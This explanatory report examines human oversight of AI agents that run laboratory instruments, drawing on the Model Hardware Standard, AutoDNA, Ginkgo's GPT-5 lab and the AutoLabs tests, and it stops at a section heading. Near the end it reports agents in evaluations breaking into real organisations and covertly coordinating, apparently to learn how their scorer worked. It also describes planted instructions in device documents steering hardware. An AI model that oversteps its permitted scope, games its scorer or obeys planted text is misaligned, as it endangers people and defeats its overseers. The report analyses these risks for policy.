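# Should regulators act on reduced human oversight of AI-controlled robots and laboratory equipment?

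## How AI agents operate instruments, and which decisions people hand over

Laboratories have used automated machines for years. A liquid handler moves measured volumes of fluid between tubes, a plate reader measures the light from a tray of small samples, and a robotic arm carries the tray between the two machines. Until recently, a person wrote the program for each machine and fixed every step before the run began. An AI agent can now take over much of that work. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent connected to laboratory equipment can write the machines' programs, start them, read the measurements and choose what to try next.

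In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the results guide the following choice. The A-Lab at Berkeley, the subject of Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, pairs robots with an agent that interprets results and proposes the next round. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a 2026 essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, traces the idea back at least to Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues described in Nature in December 2023. That system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, planned and executed chemistry experiments.

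AI-controlled equipment is attractive partly because it can work at night. Unattended operation means running equipment with nobody present who could notice a fault and intervene. This conflicts with the use of human checkpoints, where work cannot continue until a person approves it. If the approver is asleep, the experiment has to wait unless somebody has removed the checkpoint. Checkpoints are one part of human oversight, which includes all the ways people direct, approve, watch, stop or review a system. Whether regulators should act when laboratories remove checkpoints depends a good deal on what the person at the checkpoint was deciding, which depends on how the machinery works.

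### From a typed request to a moving machine

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles one request, from typed instruction to bench experiment.

A user typed a request for a nucleic acid test, which reveals whether a sample contains a particular genetic sequence. The user specified the method (recombinase polymerase amplification, which copies the target sequence at a constant temperature), a fluorescence reading every five minutes, and a threshold of 3,000, above which a sample counts as positive. One agent turned this into three steps: mix the reagents, incubate them, and measure the fluorescence. A second agent turned the steps into code that instructed a pipette to transfer and mix fluid, an arm to cap and carry the tubes,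 a thermal cycler (a programmable heating block) to hold 39 °C, and a fluorometer to take the reading.

A driver is the software that turns an agent's commands into a device's own commands. AutoDNA's version divides each instrument's functions into small services, each with a plain-language description. The thermal cycler, for instance, has one service that sets a temperature and another that starts the reaction. An agent compiles these services from the instruments' technical documentation, so even the driver is partly an agent's work in this laboratory. The machines then ran, the fluorometer's readings went back to the first agent, and it reported five of the eight samples positive. A manual run classified the same samples the same way.

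Wu and colleagues also tried the coding step without the instrument descriptions. The agent then produced only generic pseudocode, with instructions such as "mix" and "incubate" that no machine could execute. With the descriptions, it produced working code and made two corrections that nobody had requested. It added a command to close the tube lids during incubation, which prevents evaporation. It also found that its program lacked a transfer step, so the thermal cycler and fluorometer would have run on empty wells. A technician would make both corrections routinely. The agent found the missing step during a pre-execution check, which tests planned commands before any device moves. Such a check handles harmless mistakes of this kind well, because the program's inconsistency was visible in its text.

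After the first movement, the agent can infer what is happening on the bench only from the readings, images and error codes that the instruments return. It can get this wrong. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to tell an agent that foam in the sample was causing the errors it was treating as software bugs.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Devices from different makers rarely share a programming interface, so a laboratory that wants its liquid handler to work with its robotic arm typically spends weeks or months on the integration. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, claims to cut this to hours or minutes with its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for drivers, the software that lets a computer control a device. On 27 August 2026 it opened the standard as a research preview, an early version for a first group of laboratories and manufacturers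 that apply for access. MHS began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Early partners include Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University, the quantum-computing company QuEra and the robot maker Universal Robots (Fortune, 2026), so the intended market extends well beyond biology.

An MHS driver gives access to a device through two kinds of command. A "read" command gets a value, such as the present temperature, and a "write" command sets one, such as the target temperature. Both kinds may need watching, because a read command may also have a physical effect. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that taking a measurement can use up material or expose a specimen.

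To operate an unfamiliar machine, an agent needs to know more than the machine's commands. The weight of a robot arm, for example, matters for moving it safely. Such facts tend to be in a paper manual or a technician's memory. MHS lets users record them in tags, in ordinary language, either by writing them directly or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply.

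Those operating limits are bounds on what a device may do, such as a maximum temperature, and they hold whatever the agent requests. MHS partners describe them as independent of the AI model. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that Virginie Ruetten, a scientist at Janelia who images zebrafish, relies on them to stop an agent from applying so much laser power that it bleaches her sample. Keeping the limits independent of the model is sound, because a limit that depends on the agent's judgement fails when that judgement does. But if the limits come from what the user wrote in the tags, a wrong number in a tag sets a wrong limit.

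Outsiders cannot yet test how well the enforcement works, so the claims about safety limits rest on the word of Anthropic and its partners. Two days after the announcement, *Model Hardware Standard*, an article on the blog of the Italian software company noze, noted that Anthropic had not published the text of the specification, a written security model, or a conformance suite (a set of tests that would show whether a given driver obeys the standard).

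MHS also follows earlier standards in its field. SiLA 2 has connected laboratory instruments since 2018, and OPC UA LADS, a specification for laboratory and analytical devices, followed in January 2024. Both were designed for workflow software, which can branch according to a measurement but uses a set of actions that somebody fixed before the run, whereas an agent chooses its actions during the run.

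An AI agent can operate instruments in three ways. It can go through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets AI models use outside tools. It can type text commands at the command line, as an engineer would. It can also use code files, which are programs that chain together driver commands for one or several devices. Anthropic recommends code files for long tasks and for tasks in which a device must act faster than the model can reason.

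The choice of route matters for oversight because a code file can run without the agent. In an example from Anthropic, to align a laser, Claude made a small adjustment, checked through a camera where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it had worked out how the adjustments moved the beam. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser in one command, with no further reasoning by Claude. The script replaced the agent's live decisions with a fixed program of the kind laboratories have always run, except that an AI wrote it.

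A person can read a fixed script, test it under adverse conditions, approve it once and expect it to behave the same way next month, but it may fail in situations its author did not foresee. A live agent may cope with those situations, but it decides what to do as it runs, so people can only set limits on its decisions beforehand, not approve them. A success rate measured on a script is therefore weak evidence of how a live agent would do on the same equipment. QuEra's well-publicised laser-recovery program, for example, is a script that an agent developed and that now runs without one.

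The noze article describes an agent in the Carnegie Mellon pilot making choices about the experiment as it ran. This contradicts the article's suggestion that in every pilot the agent produces a fixed program and then takes no further part.

### Two whole laboratories

MHS connects instruments. Two other projects handed AI agents the full cycle of designing, running and interpreting experiments, and their published accounts show which tasks staff still did.

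Ginkgo Bioworks runs an automated "cloud laboratory" in Boston, to which customers submit experiments remotely. In February 2026, Ginkgo and OpenAI reported on six months of experiments that came from OpenAI's GPT-5 model. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the task as making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique makes protein using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture contains DNA, cell extract, amino acids, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. Nobody can work out the right proportions from theory alone, so the problem suits a machine that can try thousands of recipes.

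GPT-5 designed the recipes one plate at a time. Each plate had 384 tiny wells, which held four copies each of 78 recipes, plus controls. Before a design went to the laboratory, a validation program compared it with a fixed template of permitted layouts, volumes, reagents and controls. Ginkgo's scheduling software, Catalyst, then translated the design into instructions for the instruments, which sit on modular carts that each have a robotic arm and are connected by a track. GPT-5 received the measurements as a data file, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them, and designed the next batch.

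Over six rounds, the laboratory ran 480 plates and, by the paper's count, tested 29,527 distinct recipes. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives different figures (two months and more than 36,000 recipes), but the paper is the better source for its own work. The best recipe produced the test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous benchmark, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett of Stanford, whose laboratory had set the benchmark, told the magazine that the result was "a pretty big deal".

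GPT-5 filled in a design, and conventional software did the rest, including operating the instruments. The validation program checked that the design was complete and that the equipment could run it. This differs from experiment screening, which assesses whether the requested experiment should be done at all. The distinction hardly matters for a fluorescent test protein, but it would be central for a pathogen.

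Smith and colleagues say that human intervention was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. That fairly describes a single run, but people did much more across the project. In the first round, variation between copies of the same recipe exceeded 40% on some plates, and GPT-5 noted this in its notebook entries. Staff responded by diluting some stock solutions, replacing one ingredient with a shorter-chained version, making another more alkaline to keep it dissolved, and testing the new stocks by hand. The median variation then fell to 17%. When GPT-5 kept suggesting reagents that the laboratory did not have, the researchers asked it to rank them and bought the ones on sale. They later changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract.

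Before the fourth round, the team also gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the preprint that described the competing benchmark. Performance jumped in that round, but the new tools, the better extract and the new DNA all arrived at about the same time, so one cannot say how much of the improvement came from the model. The headline price comes from reactions in 2-millilitre tubes, which the team ran by hand when it retested that round's best recipes. None of this diminishes the result much, but people repeatedly stopped the "autonomous" loop to repair and expand it.

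AutoDNA hands more of the work to AI. Its six agents plan procedures, search the literature, propose improvements, keep track of reagents, write control code, and schedule and check the runs. Nature published the finished work on 4 November 2026. In the largest demonstration, the agents encoded a 46-byte sentence as DNA sequences, had the instruments synthesise and store the strands, then sequenced them and recovered the text without error. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, that this cycle took 11,382 hardware operations. The 2025 preprint reported 9,365 operations on 25 instruments over nearly a week (162.9 hours).

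The paper also reports enzymatic DNA synthesis with yields matching those of expert-tuned procedures, and the detection of a cancer mutation, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), a summary of Nature's coverage. The two chores left to people are restocking reagents and servicing the hardware. 中村 (2026) writes in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the system has been shown to carry out particular experiments in a facility that people prepared for them, but has not been shown to handle research in general.

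The synthesis work shows most clearly how much the agents decided. The user asked for the highest yield and the shortest time, with yield taking priority. Wu and colleagues report that the agents compared two washing buffers, chose one, added a detergent, and raised the concentrations of a cobalt salt and then of the enzyme and building blocks. These changes raised the yield per step from 93% to 98%. The agents then shortened the reaction, but stopped when the yield slipped. They also found the list of things to vary in the literature, limited by what was in the refrigerator, whereas people had drawn up that list at Ginkgo.

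In another test, three users submitted work at once, and one procedure called for a heater that another experiment was using. The scheduling agent paused the run, the coding agent rewrote the procedure to use a thermal cycler instead, and the run resumed. Together with the other rescheduling, this saved almost three hours. The substitution was sensible, but it was also a departure, which is a change an agent makes to a procedure while the procedure is running. The agent judged from the descriptions of the two instruments that they were equivalent, which will usually be true, but there are exceptions a biologist could identify.

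### Where a person can stand

Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* sorts laboratories into six levels of autonomy, modeled on those for self-driving cars. At level 0, a scientist does everything by hand. Such scales are convenient for describing progress but less useful to a regulator, because a laboratory can hand over one decision completely and keep another, and a single level doesn't show which decisions it has handed over.

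People can still make decisions at three points. In all the systems so far, a person sets the goal. A person may also approve the procedure before it starts, as a safety officer might, and may approve departures from it once it is under way. Approving departures is harder to arrange, because they come up at inconvenient times and the equipment may be holding a sample that will spoil. These two approvals are checkpoints in the strict sense.

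A person can also watch, in the room or through a camera, while the work continues without waiting for them. Watching achieves little unless the same person can stop the machine safely. An emergency button stops the motion, but a half-finished reaction may need cooling or venting before it is safe to leave. The last form of oversight is reviewing the results, which cannot undo a spill but can catch a false conclusion. For example, outside researchers' questions about the A-Lab's 2023 paper in Nature, which claimed dozens of new materials, led to a correction.

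People also do physical tasks for the AI system. Tetsuwan Scientific, which took part in the MHS preview, reported that the system recovered from bubbles in a reagent tube by messaging an operator over Slack to carry the plate to a centrifuge and later to carry it back. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* says that Anthropic's version of the episode left out the operator. Carrying a plate is not oversight, but a person who walks across the room to load a machine may notice a leak or a smell. A laboratory that automates the carrying loses this informal check without having decided to remove it.

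The decisions people hand over can also be divided into four permissions. An agent may be allowed to operate a device within its limits. It may be allowed to use up materials, which is trivial for dye but serious for a patient's only biopsy. It may be allowed to change parts of the experiment, such as the concentrations, the number of repeats or the comparison group. In principle, it may also be allowed to change the goal, for instance by deciding that speed matters more than yield when the user had said the opposite.

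Equipment limits can keep an agent from damaging a machine, but they don't ensure that the experiment is done correctly. A thermal cycler can stay below its maximum temperature and still heat the wrong samples, and an agent can ruin a study with a series of commands that are each safe for the machine.

### Carnegie Mellon and Washington

Two of the pilots that accompanied the MHS announcement put these distinctions to work. Both used the same standard on ordinary laboratory instruments.

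The Carnegie Mellon team automated a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes as the concentration of a substance rises. The system dilutes the substance step by step, measures each dilution and fits a curve to the points. It needed a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, spread over three computers that could not communicate with one another. The plate reader had no programming interface, only buttons on a screen. Writing the drivers and the software that coordinates them took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's integration. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies the agent as Claude Opus 4.8.

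Before the experiment, the team staged six faults. They removed a plate, rotated a plate, kept the reader busy, disconnected a camera, made a device unreachable and left an emergency stop active. The system blocked all six before anything moved.

This is the right thing to test, but six faults is a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all the faults that could occur, detecting all six would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a system that misses nearly 40% of faults. In fact, the team chose the six, and each is an equipment state that a sensor or status message can reveal.

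For safety, the team used a coloured dye instead of a drug candidate. The first run had a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the readings saturated at high concentrations, meaning that more dye no longer produced more signal. The fitted curve was poor, with an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for) below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, took a fresh one, halved the top concentration to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the experiment again. The second curve fitted well and the agent accepted it. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the team reported no human input at any point.

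The agent acted as intended, since Carnegie Mellon had designed the workflow for it to evaluate the curve and adjust the range. A competent chemist would probably have done the same, because saturated points provide little information. But in one decision the agent used its permissions to consume materials and to change the experiment, and no operating limit applied to either. In other settings, discarding a measurement because the curve looks bad and repeating until it looks good is a familiar way for researchers to fool themselves. The difference is whether someone set the rule for rejecting a run beforehand. The published accounts do not describe how the team drew that boundary, including which settings the agent could vary, how many plates it could use, or what change would have required a person.

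Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used MHS for quantitative PCR (qPCR). The instrument copies a DNA sequence through repeated cycles of heating and cooling and plots the growing amount of DNA as a curve. The agent's task was to watch the curve and recognise when to stop.

Accounts differ on whether the agent consults a person before stopping the procedure. In Anthropic's summary, the agent halts it at the right moment. In *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent asks the researcher whether to stop or continue, and ends the reaction and takes the instrument to a 4 °C hold only after being told to stop. Both descriptions may be true, with the summary leaving out the human checkpoint. On balance, the essay's version looks right. The essay is a secondary account, and its writer acknowledges drafting help from an AI model, but it is much more specific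 than the summary, and the detail about the cold hold is hard to explain unless it came from the people who ran the instrument. The essay leaves open what the instrument does when nobody answers.

The table sets the two pilots beside the two whole laboratories.

| | Operating within limits | Using up materials | Changing the experiment | Changing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Ginkgo | Conventional software, following GPT-5's designs | GPT-5, from the staff's reagent list | GPT-5, between rounds | People |
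| AutoDNA | Agents | Agents, from the stock in hand | Agents, between runs and during them | People |
| Carnegie Mellon | Agent | Agent | Agent | People |
| Washington qPCR | Agent, which stops the run when told to | Not at issue | A person decides when to stop | People |

Carnegie Mellon and Washington used the same interface, MHS, but chose to delegate different amounts to AI agents. MHS would have allowed either choice, so a rule that certified the interface would not change how much laboratories delegate.

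### The four premises of the case for regulation

The argument that regulators should act on the removal of human checkpoints depends on four claims. A reasonable person can accept some and reject others, and the remedy changes with which ones they accept. For example, someone might think that agents make dangerous errors but that a tired technician clicking "approve" would not have caught them. That person has no reason to want mandatory checkpoints, but may have good reason to want mandatory operating limits.

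1. **AI agents make errors that cause physical harm.** An unnecessary second plate of dye is a cost that the laboratory bears itself. The premise needs errors that get past the driver's limits and injure people, start fires, release something dangerous or destroy property, and it needs them often enough, or badly enough, to matter.

2. **People at checkpoints catch those errors.** For that the person has to see the relevant evidence, have time to weigh it, understand the alternatives and be able to refuse. The fair comparison is with laboratories as they are, including the plate changes at four in the morning that Song described from his own work, and not with an ideal supervisor who never tires.

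3. **Engineered protections do not catch everything that people would.** Carnegie Mellon's six staged faults were all of the sort that a machine can detect. Halving a concentration was within every limit the equipment had. Much turns on how many of the harmful errors resemble the second case, and on whether engineers could turn a person's reasons for objecting into a limit or an interlock, a mechanism that blocks or stops a machine when some condition fails, such as a guard standing open.

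4. **Present rules leave a gap that new rules could close at an acceptable cost.** This is really two claims. Laboratories and factories already have legal duties about machinery, workers and hazardous materials, and some of those duties apply whoever or whatever gives the commands. Where they do run out, a new rule still has to be worth the experiments it delays, and a rule that makes a machine wait for a person takes away most of the reason for running it overnight.

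## How an AI-run instrument can cause harm

Pilots and tests published in 2026 record several kinds of mistake relevant to the first premise. Some stop the machine and produce an error message. Mistakes that make the experiment go wrong while every machine keeps working normally are harder to guard against.

### Retrying a physical fault

Genentech used MHS to automate the BCA assay, a routine colour test for the amount of protein in a sample. The researchers asked Claude to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a protein from cow's blood that laboratories use as a reference. Claude judged each speed by how closely the result matched an expert's transfer on the same plate. It chose about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's automation specialists considered both reasonable, according to noze. Claude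 also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect fluid.

Claude initially failed to deal with bubbles in a viscous protein solution. Bubbles change the volume that the pipette draws up, cause false readings from the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and spoil the final optical reading. When bubbles caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that the remedy was to move to a clean well and mix less. After the researchers explained this, Claude followed the advice for the rest of the run.

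Each attempt at a laboratory step changes the sample. This makes retrying riskier than it is in software, where it is a good habit because a failed command often leaves everything as it was. If a pump delivers a liquid but a faulty flow sensor indicates that it did not, a second attempt doubles the dose. If the liquid is salt water, the laboratory loses the sample in one well. If it is a reagent that gives off heat as it reacts, the mixture may heat up faster than the equipment can cool it. The reasoning error would be the same as in Genentech's case, which involved nothing so dangerous.

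Anthropic concedes in its *model hardware standard research preview* that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. According to noze, QuEra found that Claude could not diagnose physical faults in the company's laser hardware because it understood the equipment only as something to program. Developers have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, so these admissions deserve more weight than the success rates published beside them. The Genentech lesson about foam could be taught, and the team wrote it into reusable instructions, but someone had to recognise the foam first.

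### Wrong amounts and missing steps

An agent can also make a mistake before any machine moves. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, built a system called AutoLabs that turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in arrays of vials. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) compared 20 configurations of the system. Some used one agent, and others used a supervisor with five specialised agents under it. Some had calculation tools or a stage for checking the draft instructions. They ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, its reasoning model o3-mini, or both.

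Each configuration ran ten times on five experiments, with no human help. The easiest was a set of eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol, and the hardest was a synthesis with six reaction times and transfers between plates. The team had written a correct procedure for each experiment and scored the agents' drafts against it.

One score, F1, measures whether the draft contains the right steps. It combines the share of the agent's steps that belonged in the procedure with the share of the correct steps that the agent included, and a perfect draft scores 1. The other score measures quantities:

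error = √(average squared error across every chemical in every vial) ÷ (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

The setup with the lowest quantity error combined several agents, full reasoning, calculation tools and a guided check. Its error was about 0.03, where a perfect draft scores 0. The same setup with a single agent had the best F1 score, about 0.87.

An agent can have a root-mean-square error of only 0.03 and still get one vial badly wrong. In an experiment with a hundred combinations of chemical and vial, it would get that score if 99 were exactly right and the last was wrong by 30% of the range.

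Panapitiya and colleagues found four recurring mistakes: needless additions of solvent, wrong volumes when a stock solution was already diluted, omitted steps such as heating, stirring or capping, and units that did not match the correct procedure. The dilution mistake occurred in their electrolyte experiment, where the robot had to add ethylene carbonate from a 1% solution. A 500-microlitre sample at 0.2% needs 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate, which means 100 microlitres of the solution. The models without reasoning treated the solution as the pure chemical, so they would add only 1 microlitre of it, a hundredth of the intended amount. Switching to reasoning models cut the quantity error on this experiment by more than 80%. This mistake only leaves the electrolyte short of an additive, but an agent that similarly mistook a concentrated acid for a dilute one would add far too much acid.

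The omitted caps are a more direct hazard. One of the test experiments heats methanol with an acid to 80 °C. Methanol boils at about 65 °C, so an open vial would release flammable, poisonous vapour beside a heater. Ordinary ventilation should be enough for the 2 millilitres in a vial, but it might not be for a larger vessel.

AutoLabs has a language model check each draft procedure before a user sees it. In guided checks, the model looks for known errors one at a time, such as the wrong array of vials. In unguided checks, it looks for any mistake and can repeat the search up to five times. The trade magazine R&D World reports that guided checks improved the steps, while unguided checks caught more errors in quantity but could introduce redundant additions of water. Panapitiya and colleagues also found superfluous water in one guided configuration, and the full-reasoning systems kept splitting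 water additions despite explicit instructions. The extra steps were inefficient but not chemically wrong. However, a checker that can rewrite a procedure can also add mistakes to it, and one built on the same kind of model as the drafter may miss the same errors.

Human help had mixed effects. An expert systems engineer improved the results considerably but did not notice that a stirring speed was missing, that cap settings were on the wrong plate, or that an unintended delay disabled a timed experiment. When users without that expertise answered the system's questions, the resulting procedures were less accurate than those the system produced alone.

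PNNL's press release *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) claims that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully in every instance. But R&D World reports that the final version's files always loaded for only four of the five experiments and occasionally had trouble with the fifth, and that the robot fully executed two of the five. A file that loads can still contain the wrong amounts. AutoLabs' models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are well behind those that laboratories now connect to instruments, so its error rates probably overstate today's, but the kinds of error are likely to change more slowly than the rates.

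### Acting on an outdated picture of the equipment

A correct procedure can fail if the equipment has changed since the agent last checked it. For example, a colleague may borrow a plate, or a gripper may drop a tube without detecting the loss. The agent then sends an arm towards a space it wrongly treats as empty.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system called VERID that checks an AI agent's commands twice. VERID keeps a digital twin, a software model that tracks the state of a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm. The agent first tries its commands on a copy of the twin. When it sends them to the hardware, VERID tests them again against the twin's current state. In supervised runs, an operator's approval applies only to the script that passed, so an agent cannot get one script approved and run another.

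The second check catches only changes that have been recorded in the twin. If a plate slips and no sensor detects it, the twin and its copy are both wrong, so both checks pass.

Software can misread QuEra's lasers in the same way. After a disturbance, a laser may settle at the wrong wavelength and look locked. The recovery program described in QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) therefore compares the wavelength with an absolute reference before it reports success. In 700 trials covering seven kinds of disturbance, the program restored the correct lock 695 times and did not report success in the other five. These are the company's own figures, but the design is sensible because a laser at the wrong wavelength is unlikely to pass the check.

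### Failures that raise no alarm

Tetsuwan Scientific had its robots make 9,143 dispenses across 300 types of transfer so that it could predict how precisely they pipette. About a third of the variation came from evaporation rather than pipetting, because wells at the edges of the plates dry out faster than those in the middle.

Every machine had carried out its instructions. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Tetsuwan's remedies included filling wells to a constant volume beforehand, measuring blanks, excluding bubbles from the images and dispensing in random order. Evaporation still occurs with random order, but the drier wells no longer always coincide with one type of transfer.

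It would be unfair to blame the episode on AI, since edge evaporation is well known and its size surprised the people at Tetsuwan too. But in a closed loop, each result determines the next experiment, so a biased measurement can misdirect a whole night's work before anybody looks at the data. King (2026) warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that such systems could "automate error", and this is one way that could happen.

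*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists contamination, gradual drift and sample mix-ups among the things that can invalidate a sound plan. A mix-up is especially hard to detect from the readings, because each reading may be accurate but belong to a different sample. That might waste a month in basic research, but in a diagnostic laboratory a patient could receive treatment for somebody else's disease.

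A notation that prevents crashes in chemistry software can also hide mistakes. Agents usually handle molecules as strings of characters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Molecular LLM Agents* that a misplaced digit in the common SMILES notation can make a string unreadable, which halts the work. In another notation, SELFIES, every string describes a chemically valid molecule. This prevents many crashes, but a valid molecule may still be unstable or not the one the user wanted. A mistake that would halt the work in SMILES may produce a readable but different molecule in SELFIES.

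### Pursuing the measured target

An agent improves whatever its user asks it to improve, and the request may leave out something important. For instance, AutoDNA's agents raised the concentration of a cobalt salt to increase the yield. Cobalt salts are toxic, but the request didn't tell the agents to take toxicity into account. This hardly matters in the tiny volumes used for DNA synthesis. But an agent asked to increase yield and speed in a chemical reactor could choose higher temperatures and more reactive ingredients, unless someone had set an operating limit that prevented it.

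QuEra's tuning experiment gives some idea of how a measured target can differ from the real aim. The agent adjusted twelve feedback settings to reduce an error signal from the laser, which noze reports fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, a factor of ten. QuEra puts the reduction in the laser's frequency noise at a factor of five. A separate instrument, which the agent could not use to optimise, measured the spread of the laser's frequency at 21 kilohertz, against 58 for a specialist's manual tuning, a factor of less than three. The three figures measure different things and cannot strictly be compared, but one would expect the largest gain in the number the agent was trying to improve.

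The gain was real by every measure. The specialist's tuning had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz that the usual instruments did not show, and the agent's settings suppressed it roughly a thousandfold. QuEra also credits its laser specialist with stopping the agent, more than once, from pursuing things that looked right but were wrong. The company describes no case in which the agent gave up safety for a better score, so physical danger from this kind of failure remains a prediction based on how optimisation works.

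### Hostile instructions and agents outside their scope

King argues that science suits AI partly because an experiment does not try to deceive the scientist. But agents also read manuals, messages and web pages, which are less trustworthy, and they cannot always tell information from an instruction that somebody has planted there. MHS describes devices in ordinary language, and AutoDNA's agents build drivers from technical documents, so false device descriptions or documents could influence the hardware. An intruder might also take over the agent's account or the laboratory's network and send commands directly. Networked instruments were already at risk of intrusion, but agents add connections between machines and let more kinds of text influence them.

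Agents have also exceeded their permitted scope with no outsider involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These were hacking tests, which gave the agents both the means and a reason to break into computers,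 so they are weak evidence of how often an agent running a protein assay would do anything similar. They do show that an agent may get past an intended boundary, so a laboratory should not keep its safety limits in software that the agent can alter. Laboratory errors can also have physical consequences, and noze observes that software isolation cannot contain an error once a command has moved an arm.

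### What the tests of AI models measure

The best-known test of hazard knowledge is LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2024 and later enlarged. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, in which a model has to identify hazards or predict the consequences of an action. None of the 19 models in the enlarged study scored above 70% on identifying hazards, but GPT-4o outperformed the human participants in the original study. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The human comparison is a reason not to assume that the person at a checkpoint is better at chemistry than the model, though that person may still be the only one who can see a physical warning sign such as foam.

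Knowing about a hazard and controlling equipment safely are different skills. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested an agent that creates and monitors laboratory procedures, with automated validation and error correction. Across simulated chemistry, biology and materials science laboratories, it produced a successful procedure on the first attempt 97% of the time. Simulation is a reasonable place to begin, but it reproduces only the behaviour that programmers have included, so a liquid that would foam in a real laboratory may not foam in a simulated one. The other 3% of procedures matter most for safety, and the success rate does not show how they failed. A procedure that the software refuses to run causes a delay, whereas one that runs at the wrong temperature could start a fire.

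Newer benchmarks deal more directly with the equipment. *Labference* (2026) covers how reasoning connects to action in robotic laboratories, and *BEAKER* (2026) covers models that act as the "brains" of self-driving chemical laboratories. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends reporting separate results for rejected commands, conflicting actions, outdated information and revoked access. Such results are a better basis for regulation than task completion, because an agent can complete nearly every task and still handle the rare dangerous one badly.

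### How serious the harm has been

The table orders the possible consequences roughly by severity, with the nearest case from the laboratories described so far.

| Consequence | Nearest case | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sample | Genentech's foaming well | The laboratory, or a patient if the sample is irreplaceable |
| Invalid result | Tetsuwan's evaporation, found during analysis | The laboratory, then anyone who relies on the result |
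| Damaged equipment | No damage reported; QuEra's agent controlled about $0.7 million of hardware | The owner |
| Injury | None reported | Staff and maintenance workers |
| Fire or toxic release | None reported; some AutoLabs drafts omitted capping or heating steps | Staff, firefighters and neighbours |
| Release of a pathogen | None reported | The public |

The laboratory suffers most of the harm in the upper rows and has good reason to prevent it without a regulator. The harm in the lower rows falls largely on other people, which makes the case for regulation stronger, but there is less evidence for it.

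How much harm a mistake causes depends heavily on what the laboratory handles. Too much stirring makes a protein solution foam, but it can put droplets into the air if the liquid is an infectious culture. A regulator could therefore learn more about the risk from a list of the materials and energy sources an agent can access than from the name of its model.

Accounts of the A-Lab, AutoDNA, Ginkgo's laboratory, AutoLabs and the MHS pilots mention no injury, fire, toxic release or escape of a pathogen. This is somewhat reassuring, but project reports and magazine articles don't systematically record accidents. Many of the experiments were also chosen to be harmless. For example, Carnegie Mellon used dye, and Ginkgo made a fluorescent test protein.

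The A-Lab is a more demanding case because it bakes powders in industrial ovens overnight with nobody present. Scientific American reports that its robots halt when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and that a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem from bed. The laboratory has been running for three years. Even if it has had no serious accident in that time, its record alone cannot show that such accidents are rare, because three years without one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about one a year.

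Accidents with conventional robots do not supply the missing evidence. Industrial robots have injured and killed workers for decades while following fixed programs, which shows that a moving arm is dangerous whatever controls it. An accident would support the first premise only if it resulted from something the agent chose, such as a retry, a substituted instrument or a wrong quantity. So far, the published cases establish the premise for lost samples and invalid results, and any worse harm is inferred from the same mechanisms.

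Unattended operation also changes which accidents are likely. Removing people from the room may well reduce injuries from moving machinery, but a small fire or leak has longer to grow when nobody is there to notice it.

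## Whether people at checkpoints catch the errors

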